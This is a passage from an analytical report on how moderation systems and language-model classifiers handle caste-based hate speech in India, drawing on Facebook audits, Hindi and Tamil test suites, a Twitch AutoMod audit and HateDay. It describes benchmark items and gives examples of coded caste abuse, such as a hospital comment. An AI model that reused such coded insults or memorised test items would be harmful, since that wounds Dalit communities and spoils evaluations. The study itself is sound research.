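Facebook's rules had named caste for less than a year when Equality Labs, an activist group, published its audit of Facebook in India in 2019. The group found that 13 per cent of the hateful posts concerned caste, according to Kumar. These included slurs, mockery of Ambedkar and insults about work such as manual scavenging. Ninety-three per cent of the posts reported to Facebook stayed up.

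Neither percentage describes Facebook as a whole, because an advocacy group gathered the posts and judged which were hateful. Activists who know where to look will find more abuse than a random sample would contain. The 13 per cent is a share of the hateful posts, not of all posts by Indians on Facebook. The 93 per cent covers reported posts of all kinds, so it does not show whether Facebook handled caste worse than religion or gender.

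Even allowing for considerable disagreement about definitions, Facebook's record is poor. It removed only 7 of every 100 reported posts. If half of the reported posts broke none of its rules, at least 43 of the other 50, or 86 per cent, would have stayed up.

The auditors also tried Facebook's reporting forms and found several versions. Only one offered "social caste" as an option, and they could not get that version to appear again. Kumar later found the option in the form, which is an improvement but does not show that Facebook removed more of the posts people reported.

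Thenmozhi Soundararajan, who co-wrote the audit, told HuffPost India that Facebook had failed to follow its own standards and lacked cultural understanding of the problems marginalised Indian users faced. A few months later, the campaign group Avaaz made a similar complaint, accusing Facebook of neglecting hate speech in the Indian state of Assam. According to The Verge (2019), the company replied that it had "clear rules against hate speech" that covered caste, nationality, ethnicity and religion, and that experts in India had contributed to them. The rules did cover caste by then, but that did not answer Avaaz's complaint that Facebook refused to spend enough on protecting people.

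### What the companies count

The removal figures that companies publish can look impressive even when the companies remove very little. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful comments and a platform removes 40, of which its software found 38 before anyone reported them. The platform can truthfully say that it found 95 per cent of the hate speech it removed before users reported it, even though it left up 96 per cent of the hateful comments.

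This is roughly what leaked documents revealed about Facebook in 2021. Kumar contrasts the company's public figure of over 90 per cent with internal estimates that it removed only 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech. Those estimates cover all hate speech, so the removal rate for caste abuse could be higher or lower. TikTok reports that over 96 per cent of the content its software removed in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it. That figure also excludes content the software missed.

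In 2021 Kain and colleagues found no separate figures for caste in the transparency reports of Facebook, Twitter or YouTube, though such figures would help. Facebook could presumably have produced some, since its form let users select caste. The researchers asked platforms to publish figures on removals, appeals and restored posts for each protected characteristic.

A California law, AB 587, required social media companies to disclose information about categories of content. A federal appeals court ruled against that requirement in 2024, and TikTok cites the decision as its reason for omitting the information from its April 2026 filing. The filing describes TikTok's moderation methods at length but does not show how much caste abuse the company removed.

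Counts of user reports would be an unreliable substitute. Some activists Kain and colleagues interviewed had stopped checking on their reports because they expected nothing to happen. One feared that a complaint would backfire on the complainant, as happens to Dalits who go to the police. Abusers also use the reporting forms, and one Twitter user urged others to mass-report an anti-caste activist's account to silence him. The count for caste could therefore be low because targets have given up reporting, or inflated by reports against the people the rule protects.

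Some complaints bypass the forms. One interviewee with a large following phoned Twitter's policy director after the ordinary process failed, and the post came down. In October 2025, about six years after YouTube added caste to its rules, the Indian human rights group Citizens for Justice and Peace wrote to YouTube's legal department to demand the removal of videos about India's chief justice. It said the videos contained anti-Dalit propaganda and incited violence (*Urgent complaint for immediate takedown and channel suspension*, 2025).

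## Caste names, slurs and mixed scripts

The same caste name can be an official term, a self-description or an insult. An Indian district office writes it on the certificate a student needs for a reserved college place. The student may put it proudly in an online profile, and a neighbour may shout it in the street to humiliate the student's family. Under Indian law, saying a caste name is an offence only if the speaker uses it as abuse.

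A word-list filter detects only whether a word is present, so it cannot tell whether a caste name is being used as an insult. Suppose a caste name appears in 1,000 posts. In 100 of them it is an insult, and the other 900 are job notices, news reports, family histories and complaints about discrimination. The filter wrongly flags those 900 posts if the name is on the list and misses the 100 insults if it isn't, with no setting in between. Both errors affect the same community, whose members either receive the abuse or lose their own posts.

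Slurs about race or sexuality usually cause less trouble of this kind because a polite alternative exists. Most writers who mean no harm avoid the slur, so most of its uses are hostile. Members of a Scheduled Caste, however, may have no legal name for their community other than the one used as a slur.

Trained classifiers are subtler than word lists, but they can make the same mistakes. If nearly every training example that names a group is abusive, the classifier learns to treat the name itself as evidence of abuse and may flag "My mother is a Dalit." If a caste name never appears in the training examples, the classifier has learned no meaning for it and treats an insult that relies on the name as harmless.

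*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) tests this problem with slurs against women in Hinglish, which is Hindi in Latin letters mixed with English. In a typical pair of sentences, one reports that somebody called a woman a slur, which the test counts as misogynistic, and the other says that calling a woman that slur is wrong. Half of the 144 sentences with a slur are abuse and half are protests, so a rule that flags every slur is right half the time.

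The researchers trained five simple classifiers on some sentence patterns and tested them on others. The best one correctly classified 75 per cent of the abusive slur sentences and 68 per cent of the protests. Sentences with caste names are probably harder to classify, because the protests in this test contain clues such as "wrong" or "don't say", which a person stating their own caste has no reason to use.

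The same paper also shows how a badly made test can hide the problem. Somebody had replaced the offensive words in an existing collection of Hinglish comments with coded placeholders, so a rule that flagged every comment containing a placeholder scored 100 per cent.

### A test with separate scores for Dalits

Most tests of hate speech filters report only an overall score. *HateCheckHIn* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2022) is a Hindi test that gives a separate score for each target group. It is a functional test, which means its short sentences are grouped by the ability they check, such as recognising a threat or not flagging a compliment.

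The suite has 5,884 cases, 4,468 hateful and 1,416 harmless. It takes 28 of its 34 batches from HateCheck, an earlier English suite, and adds six new ones for mixed languages and scripts. Most cases come from templates such as "I hate [group]", filled with ten groups: Hindus, Muslims, Bangladeshis, Pakistanis, eunuchs, Dalits, women, "lower caste" people, the British and homosexuals. Two doctoral students checked the labels and agreed almost perfectly. Forty-three cases were removed because they seemed unrealistic. The suite uses a United Nations definition of hate speech, which mentions descent but not caste and was evidently taken to cover Dalits.

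They tested three models. Two were versions of multilingual BERT, a language model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They trained one version further on tweets from HASOC, a 2021 research competition, and the other on tweets from a competition called CONSTRAINT. The third was Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw team, which they tested in December 2021. They counted a sentence as flagged if Perspective gave it a "toxicity" score of at least 50 per cent. Toxicity is broader than hate speech and includes swearing. Perspective's "identity attack" score would have suited the task better, but it did not yet cover Hindi.

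All three models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what a good filter could do today. The scores are still useful because they show which kinds of sentence led to errors. The table converts the results into errors per 1,000 cases.

| Group in the test case | Perspective | Model trained on HASOC | Model trained on CONSTRAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 489 | 448 | 462 |
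| Dalits | 463 | 381 | 434 |
| "Lower caste" people | 415 | 477 | 591 |
| Bangladeshis | 378 | 756 | 534 |
| Hindus | 368 | 398 | 284 |
| Women | 366 | 528 | 588 |
| Pakistanis | 312 | 546 | 377 |
| Eunuchs | 306 | 711 | 613 |
| Muslims | 295 | 359 | 288 |
| Homosexuals | 204 | 559 | 561 |
| All cases | 361 | 501 | 461 |

Perspective judged 53.7 per cent of the Dalit cases and 58.5 per cent of the "lower caste" cases correctly, compared with 70.5 per cent for Muslims and 79.6 per cent for homosexuals. Its error rate for Dalits was more than twice its error rate for homosexuals, although the sentences were mostly the same apart from the group's name.

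Perspective did even worse on the British, with 489 errors per 1,000, so the results don't show that it neglected disadvantaged groups in particular. Perhaps its training data contained little Hindi abuse of either the British or Dalits, but this is a guess because the researchers did not know what data its developers had used.

The two models trained on Indian tweets both did better on Dalit cases than on the suite as a whole. The HASOC model got 61.9 per cent of Dalit cases right, against 49.9 per cent overall, and the CONSTRAINT model got 56.6 per cent, against 53.9 per cent overall. But the CONSTRAINT model scored only 40.9 per cent on "lower caste" people, a group that largely overlaps with Dalits. That gap of nearly 16 points suggests that the model was reacting more to the words than to the social position they describe.

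The group scores also combine misses with false flags. About four-fifths of the cases that name a group are hateful, so a rule that flagged every sentence containing the word "Dalit" would score roughly 80 per cent on Dalit cases and beat all three models. The HASOC model wrongly flagged nearly three-quarters of the neutral and positive statements about groups, so its good result for Dalits may be partly due to indiscriminate flagging.

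Perspective had the opposite weakness and often missed abuse. It judged about 96 per cent of the neutral and positive statements correctly, so it did not generally flag a sentence just for naming a group. It made 270 errors on the 583 Dalit cases. If the usual fifth of those cases were harmless, it could have wrongly flagged only about 120 sentences, so at least 150 of the errors must have been missed abuse.

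### Slurs

All three models missed most hateful sentences built around a slur. Perspective caught 47 of 148 (31.8 per cent), and the other two caught 36.5 and 34.5 per cent. But Perspective caught 93 per cent of direct threats. A threat contains a verb such as "kill", which means much the same whoever the target is, while a model can recognise a slur only if the word appeared in its training data.

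These figures combine slurs against all the groups, so they do not measure how well the models recognised caste slurs specifically. The paper's example is a slur against women.

A proper test of caste slurs would need the same caste names used both as insults and neutrally, and even careful researchers can find the two uses hard to tell apart. One batch of sentences in *HateCheckHIn* is supposed to contain "reclaimed slurs", insults that their targets have adopted with pride. The paper's example is "We Adivasis will keep fighting for our rights", but "Adivasi" is an ordinary self-description that a hostile speaker can also use as an insult. Perspective correctly flagged none of the 60 sentences in the batch, while the HASOC model flagged 45 per cent and the CONSTRAINT model a third.

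### Why a change of script defeats a model

Hindi has its own script, Devanagari, but many people type it in Latin letters on their phones and mix in English words. Das and colleagues wrote 1,130 hateful sentences to test models on this kind of code-mixing. The table shows the percentage that each model caught.

| How the hateful sentence is written | Perspective | Model trained on HASOC | Model trained on CONSTRAINT |
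|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Latin letters | 25.5 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| Hindi in Latin letters, with the slur in Devanagari | 9.4 | 0.0 | 58.8 |
| Hindi in Devanagari, with the slur in Latin letters | 19.4 | 32.5 | 34.4 |
| English in Devanagari | 23.7 | 12.6 | 1.1 |
| English followed by Hindi in Devanagari | 66.0 | 49.3 | 46.7 |
| English followed by Hindi in Latin letters | 46.3 | 5.0 | 65.0 |

Perspective caught 71 per cent of plain expressions of hatred in Devanagari but only 25.5 per cent of the hateful sentences in Latin letters. The HASOC model caught none of the 310 sentences in Latin letters. The paper's example for both batches is "I hate [group]", so the meaning can stay the same when the script changes.

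People who know both scripts barely notice the switch, because the Hindi word for hatred, *nafrat*, sounds the same in either one. A language model has no access to the sound. It processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, and the Devanagari and Latin spellings of *nafrat* share no characters and therefore no tokens. What the model learns about one spelling carries over to the other only if both appeared in similar contexts in its training text. Multilingual BERT was trained on Wikipedia, where Hindi articles are in Devanagari.

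A second difficulty is that Hindi has no standard spelling in Latin letters. Two people may spell the same word with different vowels, and each spelling can produce different tokens. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) cites Sheth and colleagues, who identify unstandardised spelling and a shortage of mixed-language training text as persistent obstacles for multilingual systems. A caste name may have several Latin spellings, none of them common in the training data, and a short name may match an unrelated English word.

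The CONSTRAINT model's score of 59 per cent may not be good evidence that the right training data solves the problem, because all 1,130 mixed-script sentences are hateful. A model that flagged all Hindi in Latin letters would have scored 100 per cent on them. Testing whether a model can tell hateful text from harmless text in this form also requires harmless sentences written the same way.

### Praise and protest marked as hate

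Those harmless sentences come from *Multilingual HateCheck* by Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022), a suite of 36,582 test cases in ten languages. All of its Hindi is in Latin letters. Jigsaw, which helped develop Perspective, commissioned the work. The main model they tested was a version of the multilingual model XLM-T, trained on tweets in more than 30 languages and then on labelled hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, but none in Hindi. Its macro-F1 was lower for Hindi than for any of the other nine languages.

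The model caught 75 per cent of plainly expressed hatred in Hindi but correctly judged only 40.0 per cent of positive statements about the same groups, wrongly flagging the rest as hateful. It was right on 49.3 per cent of neutral statements and 10 per cent of sentences that deny hatred, such as "I don't hate [group]". The researchers conclude that the model relied partly on crude rules, such as treating a group's name as a sign of hate.

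Denunciations of hate fared very badly too. The model judged only 17.1 per cent correctly when the writer quoted the hateful remark, and 13.7 per cent when the writer referred to it directly. Das and colleagues' three models had the same trouble with Hindi in Devanagari:

| Model | Denunciations that quote hate | Denunciations that refer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 30.0% correct | 58.9% correct |
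| Model trained on HASOC | 14.7% correct | 15.6% correct |
| Model trained on CONSTRAINT | 44.7% correct | 43.3% correct |
| XLM-T, Hindi in Latin letters | 17.1% correct | 13.7% correct |

Perspective classified praise almost perfectly, so group names alone did not trigger its flags. But it flagged 70 per cent of denunciations that quoted an insult, apparently because it gave the hostile words more weight than the sentence around them.

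People who report caste abuse often have to repeat the abusive words. A student might write that a classmate called them a caste name again today and the teacher laughed, and include the name because the post makes little sense without it. If software removes the post automatically, Meta's exception for people who condemn hateful speech helps only after an appeal. The software can't remove the original insult, because it was spoken in a classroom.

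Neither suite shows how often this happens to Dalits. Das and colleagues do not break down their counter-speech results by group. *Multilingual HateCheck* represents lower castes in Hindi with the word "shudra", the name of a varna that does not include Dalits. Its definition of protected groups follows American, British and European law and omits caste, although its Hindi cases include it. The main results score target groups separately only in French, Italian and Mandarin, so lower castes have no separate score.

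### Educational speech on Twitch

Those tests used models in a laboratory or through a developer's interface. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited AutoMod, a filter already in use on the streaming site Twitch, where it checks live chat for broadcasters. They had bots post around 300,000 messages on private streams in December 2024 and January 2025. With its discrimination filters at their strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22 per cent of the hateful messages.

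Two smaller experiments showed how heavily AutoMod depended on particular words. In one, the researchers took 110 hateful messages without slurs that AutoMod had let through, and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110.

In the other experiment, the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to use them in harmless sentences, some educational and some empowering. AutoMod blocked 89.5 per cent of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest. Twitch's own guidelines allow people to use otherwise forbidden words in an empowering way if the intent is clear.

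AutoMod also ignored the rest of the conversation. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether the researchers sent only those messages or mixed in 100 harmless ones. A filter like this cannot use an earlier message to tell whether someone is stating their own caste or insulting another person's.

The audit did not test caste, and all its messages were in English. Twitch's guidelines list caste as a protected characteristic, but the descriptions of AutoMod's four discrimination filters do not mention it. The descriptions cover disability; misogyny; sexuality and gender; and race, ethnicity and religion.

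Twitch also seems to remove some messages before they reach AutoMod, apparently using a list of forbidden words. According to *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, this step accounted for 37.4 per cent of the anti-Black messages caught in one experiment, but only 6.1 per cent of the anti-Jewish and 8.6 per cent of the anti-Muslim ones. The difference is probably due to one notorious slur against Black people, which appeared very often among the removed messages. A word list best protects groups whose slurs its compilers know. Adding caste names to it would extend that protection, but would also block messages in which Dalits use those names for themselves.

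The problem also occurs outside Twitch. Shukla and colleagues describe a parallel study in which Hartmann and colleagues examined commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's. Most of the services flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, and they often relied on group names.

### What large language models have improved

A large language model is trained on far more Hindi than the older classifiers were and can use the whole sentence as context. In an early test, this reduced misses much more than false flags. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) ran GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on *Multilingual HateCheck*. They gave it a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes or no answer on each sentence. The table compares GPT-3.5's Hindi results with those of the 2022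 model.

| Hindi test | XLM-T, 2022 | GPT-3.5, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly expressed hatred | 75.0% correct | 95.7% correct |
| Hate with a slur | 64.4% correct | 82.2% correct |
| Neutral statements about groups | 49.3% correct | 50.7% correct |
| Positive statements about groups | 40.0% correct | 60.5% correct |
| Denunciations that quote hate | 17.1% correct | 8.2% correct |
| Denunciations that refer to hate | 13.7% correct | 4.1% correct |

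GPT-3.5 caught nearly all the plainly expressed hatred. It gave no usable answer in 10 per cent of the slur cases, and would probably have done better on them otherwise. But it was even worse than the older model at recognising that people who denounce hate are not being hateful. In English it correctly classified 41 per cent of the denunciations that quote hate, five times its rate in Hindi. Perhaps it was judging whether the sentence contained a hateful statement, even a quoted one, rather than whether the sentence itself was hateful.

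The study also gives the score for lower castes that *Multilingual HateCheck* left out. In Hindi, GPT-3.5 scored 56.0 on cases about lower castes, against 70.9 for Muslims and 71.6 for people from north-east India. It scored lower only on cases about Black people, at 53.4. The suite's Hindi sentences refer to Black people by an English word that many readers would find offensive, and speakers can use "shudra" contemptuously too. A model that flags a compliment containing either word may be reacting to the name used for the group.

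The study calls these figures macro-F1, but they are probably simple averages of the model's accuracy on hateful and harmless cases. It reports an F1 score of 96.3 for GPT-3.5 on hateful Hindi cases. About seven in ten cases in the suite are hateful, and GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged roughly three-fifths of the harmless Hindi ones, so its F1 score could not have been much above 89 even if it had caught every hateful case. The overall scores of the 2022 and 2023 models are therefore not comparable, though the percentages in the table are.

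The score of 56.0 may be the average of GPT-3.5's accuracy on hateful sentences about lower castes and its accuracy on harmless ones. If so, and if the model caught hate against lower castes as reliably as other hateful Hindi, at about 96 per cent, it judged only about 16 per cent of the harmless sentences correctly. But the definition of hate in its instructions listed race, religion and other characteristics, and left out caste. If the model followed that definition literally, it would have missed some caste abuse, and fewer of its errors would have been false flags.

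GPT-3.5 is also outdated, and later models are much better at Hindi. On Artificial Analysis' *Hindi Language* page, which compares models on reasoning tasks in Hindi, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 94 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 92. These tasks do not involve hate speech, but a model that reasons well in Hindi should at least be able to parse the grammar that distinguishes a denunciation from an insult.

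In Yadav and Bhardwaj's test of Hinglish slurs, a leading language model labelled all 416 sentences correctly, including every protest. The model had helped to write the test, so Yadav and Bhardwaj treat the result as an upper limit. They supplied a program for testing other models but had not run it. The sentences were also short and tidy, and none was about caste.

The old difficulty with quoted insults may be largely solved for clear sentences, at least in the best models. To handle caste names, a model must also know which words are names and how people in a particular region use them. Researchers now have better material for testing this, including a 2025 collection that *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of Indian language datasets, lists as the first curated Hindi dataset of caste hate. A useful test would report misses and false flags separately for each caste name, in both scripts. It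 would also measure how well the model judges other people's posts, which is a separate question from whether a chatbot refuses to write caste abuse. Those refusals can vary by language.

Shukla and colleagues gave several language models Twitch's guidelines, including the line that names caste, and asked them to judge a sample of the same messages. The models did better than AutoMod. But Twitch has to check live chat within moments, so it has a practical reason to keep a smaller, faster filter even if it performs worse.

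## Detectors trained on caste-hate data

Developers can also train a small, fast filter directly on caste abuse. The best-documented attempts come from two competitions in Tamil, a major language of southern India and Sri Lanka. In these competitions, called shared tasks, every team gets the same labelled examples, and the organisers score each team's detector on comments whose labels they have withheld. Rajiakodi, Chakravarthi and colleagues (2024) describe the first in *Overview of Shared Task on Caste and Migration Hate Speech Detection* and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had run a shared task on this subject before. Migration here mostly means moving within India, and two of the published examples attack North Indians and traders who have come to the Tamil-speaking south.

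The best macro-F1 rose from 0.82 in 2024 to 0.88 in 2025. The 2025 score depends heavily on how the organisers gathered, labelled and split the comments, so it may not mean that detecting caste abuse in Tamil is nearly solved.

### From YouTube comments to a trained detector

For *Findings of the Shared Task on Caste and Migration Hate Speech Detection*, Rajiakodi, Chakravarthi and colleagues collected comments from YouTube videos about caste and migration. They found the videos using hashtags and keywords such as a Tamil word for North Indians, the names of caste groups and a dispute over a temple. They then removed usernames and links, and dropped comments of fewer than three words. Dropping short comments removes a lot of noise, but it would also remove a comment that consists only of a caste name used as an insult.

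Under their guideline, a comment is hateful if it contains abusive, disrespectful or discriminatory language, including mockery and attempts to deny a caste or migrant group's legitimacy. The caste's rank makes no difference, so abuse between two dominant castes gets the same label as abuse of Dalits. Some labels are hard to understand without local knowledge. In one published example of caste hate, the commenter asks, in translation, why somebody wants to separate a particular group of castes, which an outsider would probably take for a political question.

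Three Tamil speakers labelled each comment independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.83, which is high for a judgement about hatred. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The leading teams mostly started from a pretrained model, which has learned general patterns of language from a large amount of text. To fine-tune it, developers show it the labelled comments, compare its predictions with the labels and adjust its internal numbers to reduce the errors. Ruman, Chowdhury and Murad (2025) describe the winning 2025 system in *CUET_N317@LT-EDI 2025*. Because hateful comments were the minority, they gave errors on those comments more weight. They allowed up to ten passes through the training comments but stopped early if the model no longer improved on a separate development set. Stopping early helps keep the model from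 memorising its examples and doing worse on new ones.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training comments | 5,355 | 5,512 |
| Development comments | 945 | 787 |
| Test comments | 1,575 | 1,576 |
| Hateful, all sets together | 3,005 | 3,005 |
| Not hateful, all sets together | 4,870 | 4,870 |
| Teams ranked | 15 | 17 |
| Best macro-F1 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Lowest macro-F1 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The 2024 winners combined three multilingual models. The lowest score that year, 0.38, is what a program would get by flagging nothing. Results on the same material vary widely with the method. The best baseline model in *Detecting caste and migration hate speech in low-resource Tamil language* (Chakravarthi, Rajiakodi and colleagues, 2025) scored only 0.73.

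### Comments the best detectors got wrong

The 2025 winner missed 84 of the 606 hateful test comments (14 per cent) and wrongly flagged 94 of the 970 harmless ones (10 per cent). One of the misclassified comments contained plain caste insults in a mixture of Tamil and English. Another was entirely in Tamil but was subtle and sarcastic. The detector classified some other mixed-language comments correctly, so mixing languages alone does not explain the errors.

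Alam, Taher and colleagues (2024), in *CUET_NLP_Manning@LT-EDI 2024*, came third in the earlier competition with a score of 0.80. Their best model, a version of multilingual BERT, got about 300 test comments wrong. They blame mixed languages, regional dialects, ambiguous statements, missing context and the small amount of training data. These explanations are plausible, but neither team counted how many errors each cause produced. A count would be useful because more dialect examples might fix some misses, while others need the video or the earlier comments.

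The winning detector correctly cleared 90 per cent of the harmless comments, even though many of them presumably mention castes, since they came from the same kinds of video as the hateful ones. Several of the older models tested on template sentences, by contrast, wrongly flagged most neutral or friendly statements about groups. If the 2025 result is sound, direct training seems to produce a detector that does more than react to a caste's name.

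### A possible leak between the two competitions

The 2025 result is open to doubt. The two competitions have exactly the same number of hateful comments and the same number of harmless ones, which suggests the organisers reshuffled one collection into new training and test sets. This would not be a problem for most teams.

The winning team, however, started from Tamilhate-BERT, a model already fine-tuned on caste-hate data from this workshop series. If that data was the 2024 training set, and the reshuffle was random, the model's training data included about 68 per cent of the 2025 test comments, with their labels. The model could have memorised some of those labels instead of inferring them from the comments.

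Ruman and colleagues attribute the model's success to its specialised training. Their four other pretrained models, which lacked that training, scored 0.78 or 0.79. But if both competitions drew on the same collection of comments, any comments the 2024 training set added would also be in the 2025 development or test set. The nine-point gain would then be a warning sign that the model had been trained on test comments.

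The runner-up's result, however, suggests that a score in the high 0.80s may be possible without a leak. That team reached 0.86 with Tamil-BERT, a general Tamil model, and the organisers say the team did not rely on outside datasets. Ruman and colleagues got only 0.78 from the same starting model, though. Neither paper discusses the overlap, but anyone with both sets of files could check for duplicates.

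The papers also give different accounts of the winning system. The organisers' summary attributes the win to a combination of several models, but the winners report that their combination scored 0.82 and that the single specialised model scored 0.88.

### Caste and migration under one label

Even a clean score of 0.88 would not show how well a detector recognises caste abuse, because the hateful label also covers hatred of migrants. Neither overview gives the number of hateful comments that concern caste.

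Suppose that 400 of the 606 hateful test comments attack migrants and 206 attack castes. A detector that caught 380 of the comments about migrants and 142 of those about castes would catch 522 in all, the same number as the winner. It would find 95 per cent of the abuse of migrants but miss almost a third of the caste abuse. The real figures may be quite different, but the published results don't rule these out.

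The shared label can also lead a detector to treat caste names as signs of hate. In one of the organisers' examples of migration hate, the writer calls for North Indians to be banished and also names their own caste, a Dalit one. The comment is hateful, but the caste name is only a self-description. A model trained on many such comments could flag Dalits for naming their own caste.

### What keyword collection leaves out

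In the 2025 competition, a system that mainly counted words and two-word phrases scored 0.78. It placed tenth of 17, ahead of several teams that used pretrained language models, and matched three of the models Ruman and colleagues tried. Its counts captured little grammar and none of the wider meaning of a sentence. Evidently, a system can handle much of the test by picking up which words tend to appear in hateful comments.

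The way the data was collected probably contributes to this. People who comment on a video about a caste dispute tend to name the castes involved. The invented remark about a graduate's grandfather and his broom would appear under a family photograph, where a search for caste names would not find it. Such remarks would then be missing from both the training data and the test data, so the test would not show whether the detector misses them. Comments on a caste video could still include coded references, but the video's subject makes them easier for an annotator to recognise.

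Test comments also resemble training comments more than future posts will. Viewers of one video argue about the same event and repeat one another's phrases. If some of those comments go into the training set and others into the test set, the detector's score partly reflects having trained on the same argument. The overviews do not mention keeping each video's comments in the same set. A stricter test would use videos from a later year, about disputes that began after the training data was collected.

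### A Hindi collection about caste alone

Sakshi Gupta and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Tamil competitions, presented the 2025 Hindi collection listed in *BhashaSutra* in *Caste-based hate speech detection in low-resource Hindi language*. Earlier Hindi collections included caste among several targets, but this one is devoted to caste hate, so it avoids the problem of a shared label.

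According to the survey, experts and a large language model shared the labelling. This is cheaper than having people label everything, but the data may contain the model's mistakes. If the model labels a taunt about quotas as harmless and no expert corrects it, the error stays in the data. If the same error is in the test set, a detector that also misses the taunt will be scored as correct. How serious this problem is depends on whether the experts reviewed every label or only the doubtful ones.

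### Detectors on an ordinary day of Twitter

Collections rich in abuse are good for training because a random sample contains very little of it. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests detectors on ordinary posts. It started from nearly all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, and drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four countries, including India. Three people labelled each sampled tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral.

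Tonneau and colleagues report that 1.7 per cent of tweets in the Indian sample are hateful, although their count of 430 hateful tweets implies 2.15 per cent. Either figure is the highest of the twelve samples, but far below the 38 per cent in the Tamil collection.

The researchers scored the detectors by average precision. To calculate it, they ranked the posts from highest to lowest detector score, found the share of posts that were hateful among those ranked at or above each hateful post, and averaged those shares. The table gives the results for India, in per cent.

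| Model | Existing Indian research collections | Indian tweets from one day |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 61.9 | 42.9 |
| Best open-source detector trained on abuse | 54.3 | 7.8 |
| Aya 23, a small language model | 52.7 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1, a small language model | 50.9 | 13.4 |

The scores fell partly because a smaller share of the Indian tweets was hateful. A detector that ranked posts at random would score about 2 per cent on those tweets, but about 38 per cent on a collection like the Tamil one. Both detectors faced this same change, yet the open-source detector's score fell much further than Perspective's. Tonneau and colleagues think Perspective did well because its developers had designed it for real-world use and unfamiliar data. The language models had only 8 billion parameters each and date from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to how well the best models of 2026 would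 do.

The winning Tamil detector has not been tested this way, but its error rates allow a rough estimate. Suppose it screened 10,000 posts, of which 170 were hateful, in line with the lower figure for India. It would catch about 146 of them and wrongly flag about 950 harmless posts, so only 13 per cent of its flags would be right. This is probably too pessimistic, since posts about cricket or the weather are easier to recognise as harmless than comments on a caste dispute. If it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless posts, 60 per cent of its flags would be right. In either case, a platform that automatically deleted flagged posts would remove many harmless ones.

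HateDay gives no separate score for caste-based hate. Tonneau and colleagues mention casteism as a form of hate found only in the Indian sample, but they group it with age, occupation, disability and social class in an "Other" category. Religious hate, mostly hostility to Muslims, made up 41 per cent of the hate in that sample. Perspective's 42.9 per cent may therefore reflect religious abuse more than caste abuse.

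A separate score for caste abuse would have been unreliable anyway. If one in twenty of the hateful Indian tweets were casteist, there would be about 21 of them, and catching one more would raise the detection rate by nearly five percentage points. A reliable score would need either a random sample many times larger or extra sampling of posts likely to contain caste abuse, with the results weighted to correct for the oversampling.

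### Who decides what counts as caste abuse

An annotator's caste could plausibly affect their labels. A Dalit annotator may recognise a reference to inherited work that a colleague from a dominant caste takes for a joke. Kain and colleagues raised a similar concern about platforms' moderators in India.

The Tamil organisers recruited annotators aged between 20 and 45 from both marginalised and dominant castes. Rajiakodi and colleagues do not say how many came from each background or whether their labels differed. HateDay's three annotators for India were two men and one woman, all Indian citizens under 30 with undergraduate degrees. The paper does not report their castes. None of these studies therefore shows whether an annotator's caste affects the labels.

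The Tamil agreement score is some evidence against a large effect of annotators' caste on their labels, at least for comments that openly attack a named group. Alpha could hardly have reached 0.83 if annotators from different castes had often disagreed about the same comments. The evidence is weaker if the three people who judged a given comment came from similar backgrounds, and the organisers do not explain how they assigned comments.

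High agreement can also come from shared ignorance. Three annotators who all fail to understand the broom remark will agree that it is harmless. If one of them understands it, a majority vote still labels it "harmless", and the detector learns the wrong label. HateDay settled disagreements by majority vote, with at least two votes needed to label a tweet hateful. Detectors disproportionately missed the hateful tweets whose label was not unanimous.

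Researchers could measure the effect directly by giving the same posts to several annotators from each caste background and publishing the individual labels. The posts would have to include coded references, since people of any caste can recognise an open threat.

### Datasets for Osu, Haratin, Muhamasheen and Burakumin

Three of the five Indian datasets that Tonneau and colleagues kept for their comparison list caste as a target. Their survey found much less coverage of descent-based groups outside India.

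None of the four Nigerian datasets listed has descent, caste or the Osu among its main targets. One covers the Fulani, an ethnic group, and another covers political discussion. The third covers ethnicity, religion and politics, and the fourth covers ethnicity, religion, gender and sexual orientation. An ethnicity label is little help in detecting abuse of the Osu, because they and the people who insult them are usually both Igbo. An annotator could still write "Osu" where a labelling scheme allows free text, but a detector would need many such examples to learn from.

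Arabic has far more labelled data. Tonneau and colleagues combined existing Arabic datasets containing 464,260 labelled items in total, compared with 590,142 in English. They do not list the groups those datasets cover, so it is unclear whether any of the data concerns the Haratin or the Muhamasheen. The best detector's average precision on a day of Arabic tweets was still only 10.2 per cent. Across the twelve samples, detectors did better where research datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked, but performance was not significantly related to the amount of labelled data.

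The annotators for the Arabic tweets came from Egypt, Tunisia and the United Arab Emirates, so they might well miss the Yemeni insult for the Muhamasheen, which looks like an ordinary word for "servants".

Japanese was the second most common language on Twitter that day, with 20.9 per cent of original tweets, but HateDay leaves it out. Tonneau and colleagues included only languages with at least one dataset in a public catalogue of hate speech research in August 2024, and Japanese had none. Japanese datasets may exist elsewhere, but a developer who relied on the catalogue would have found no Japanese data for training a detector of abuse against Burakumin or anyone else.

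## Abuse that uses no slur

Coded references give their writers an easy defence, because someone accused of casteism can always reply that nobody mentioned caste.

Suppose a hospital announces a new surgeon whose surname many local readers associate with a Dalit community. Someone comments, "Congratulations! Before I book, which admission list was she on?"

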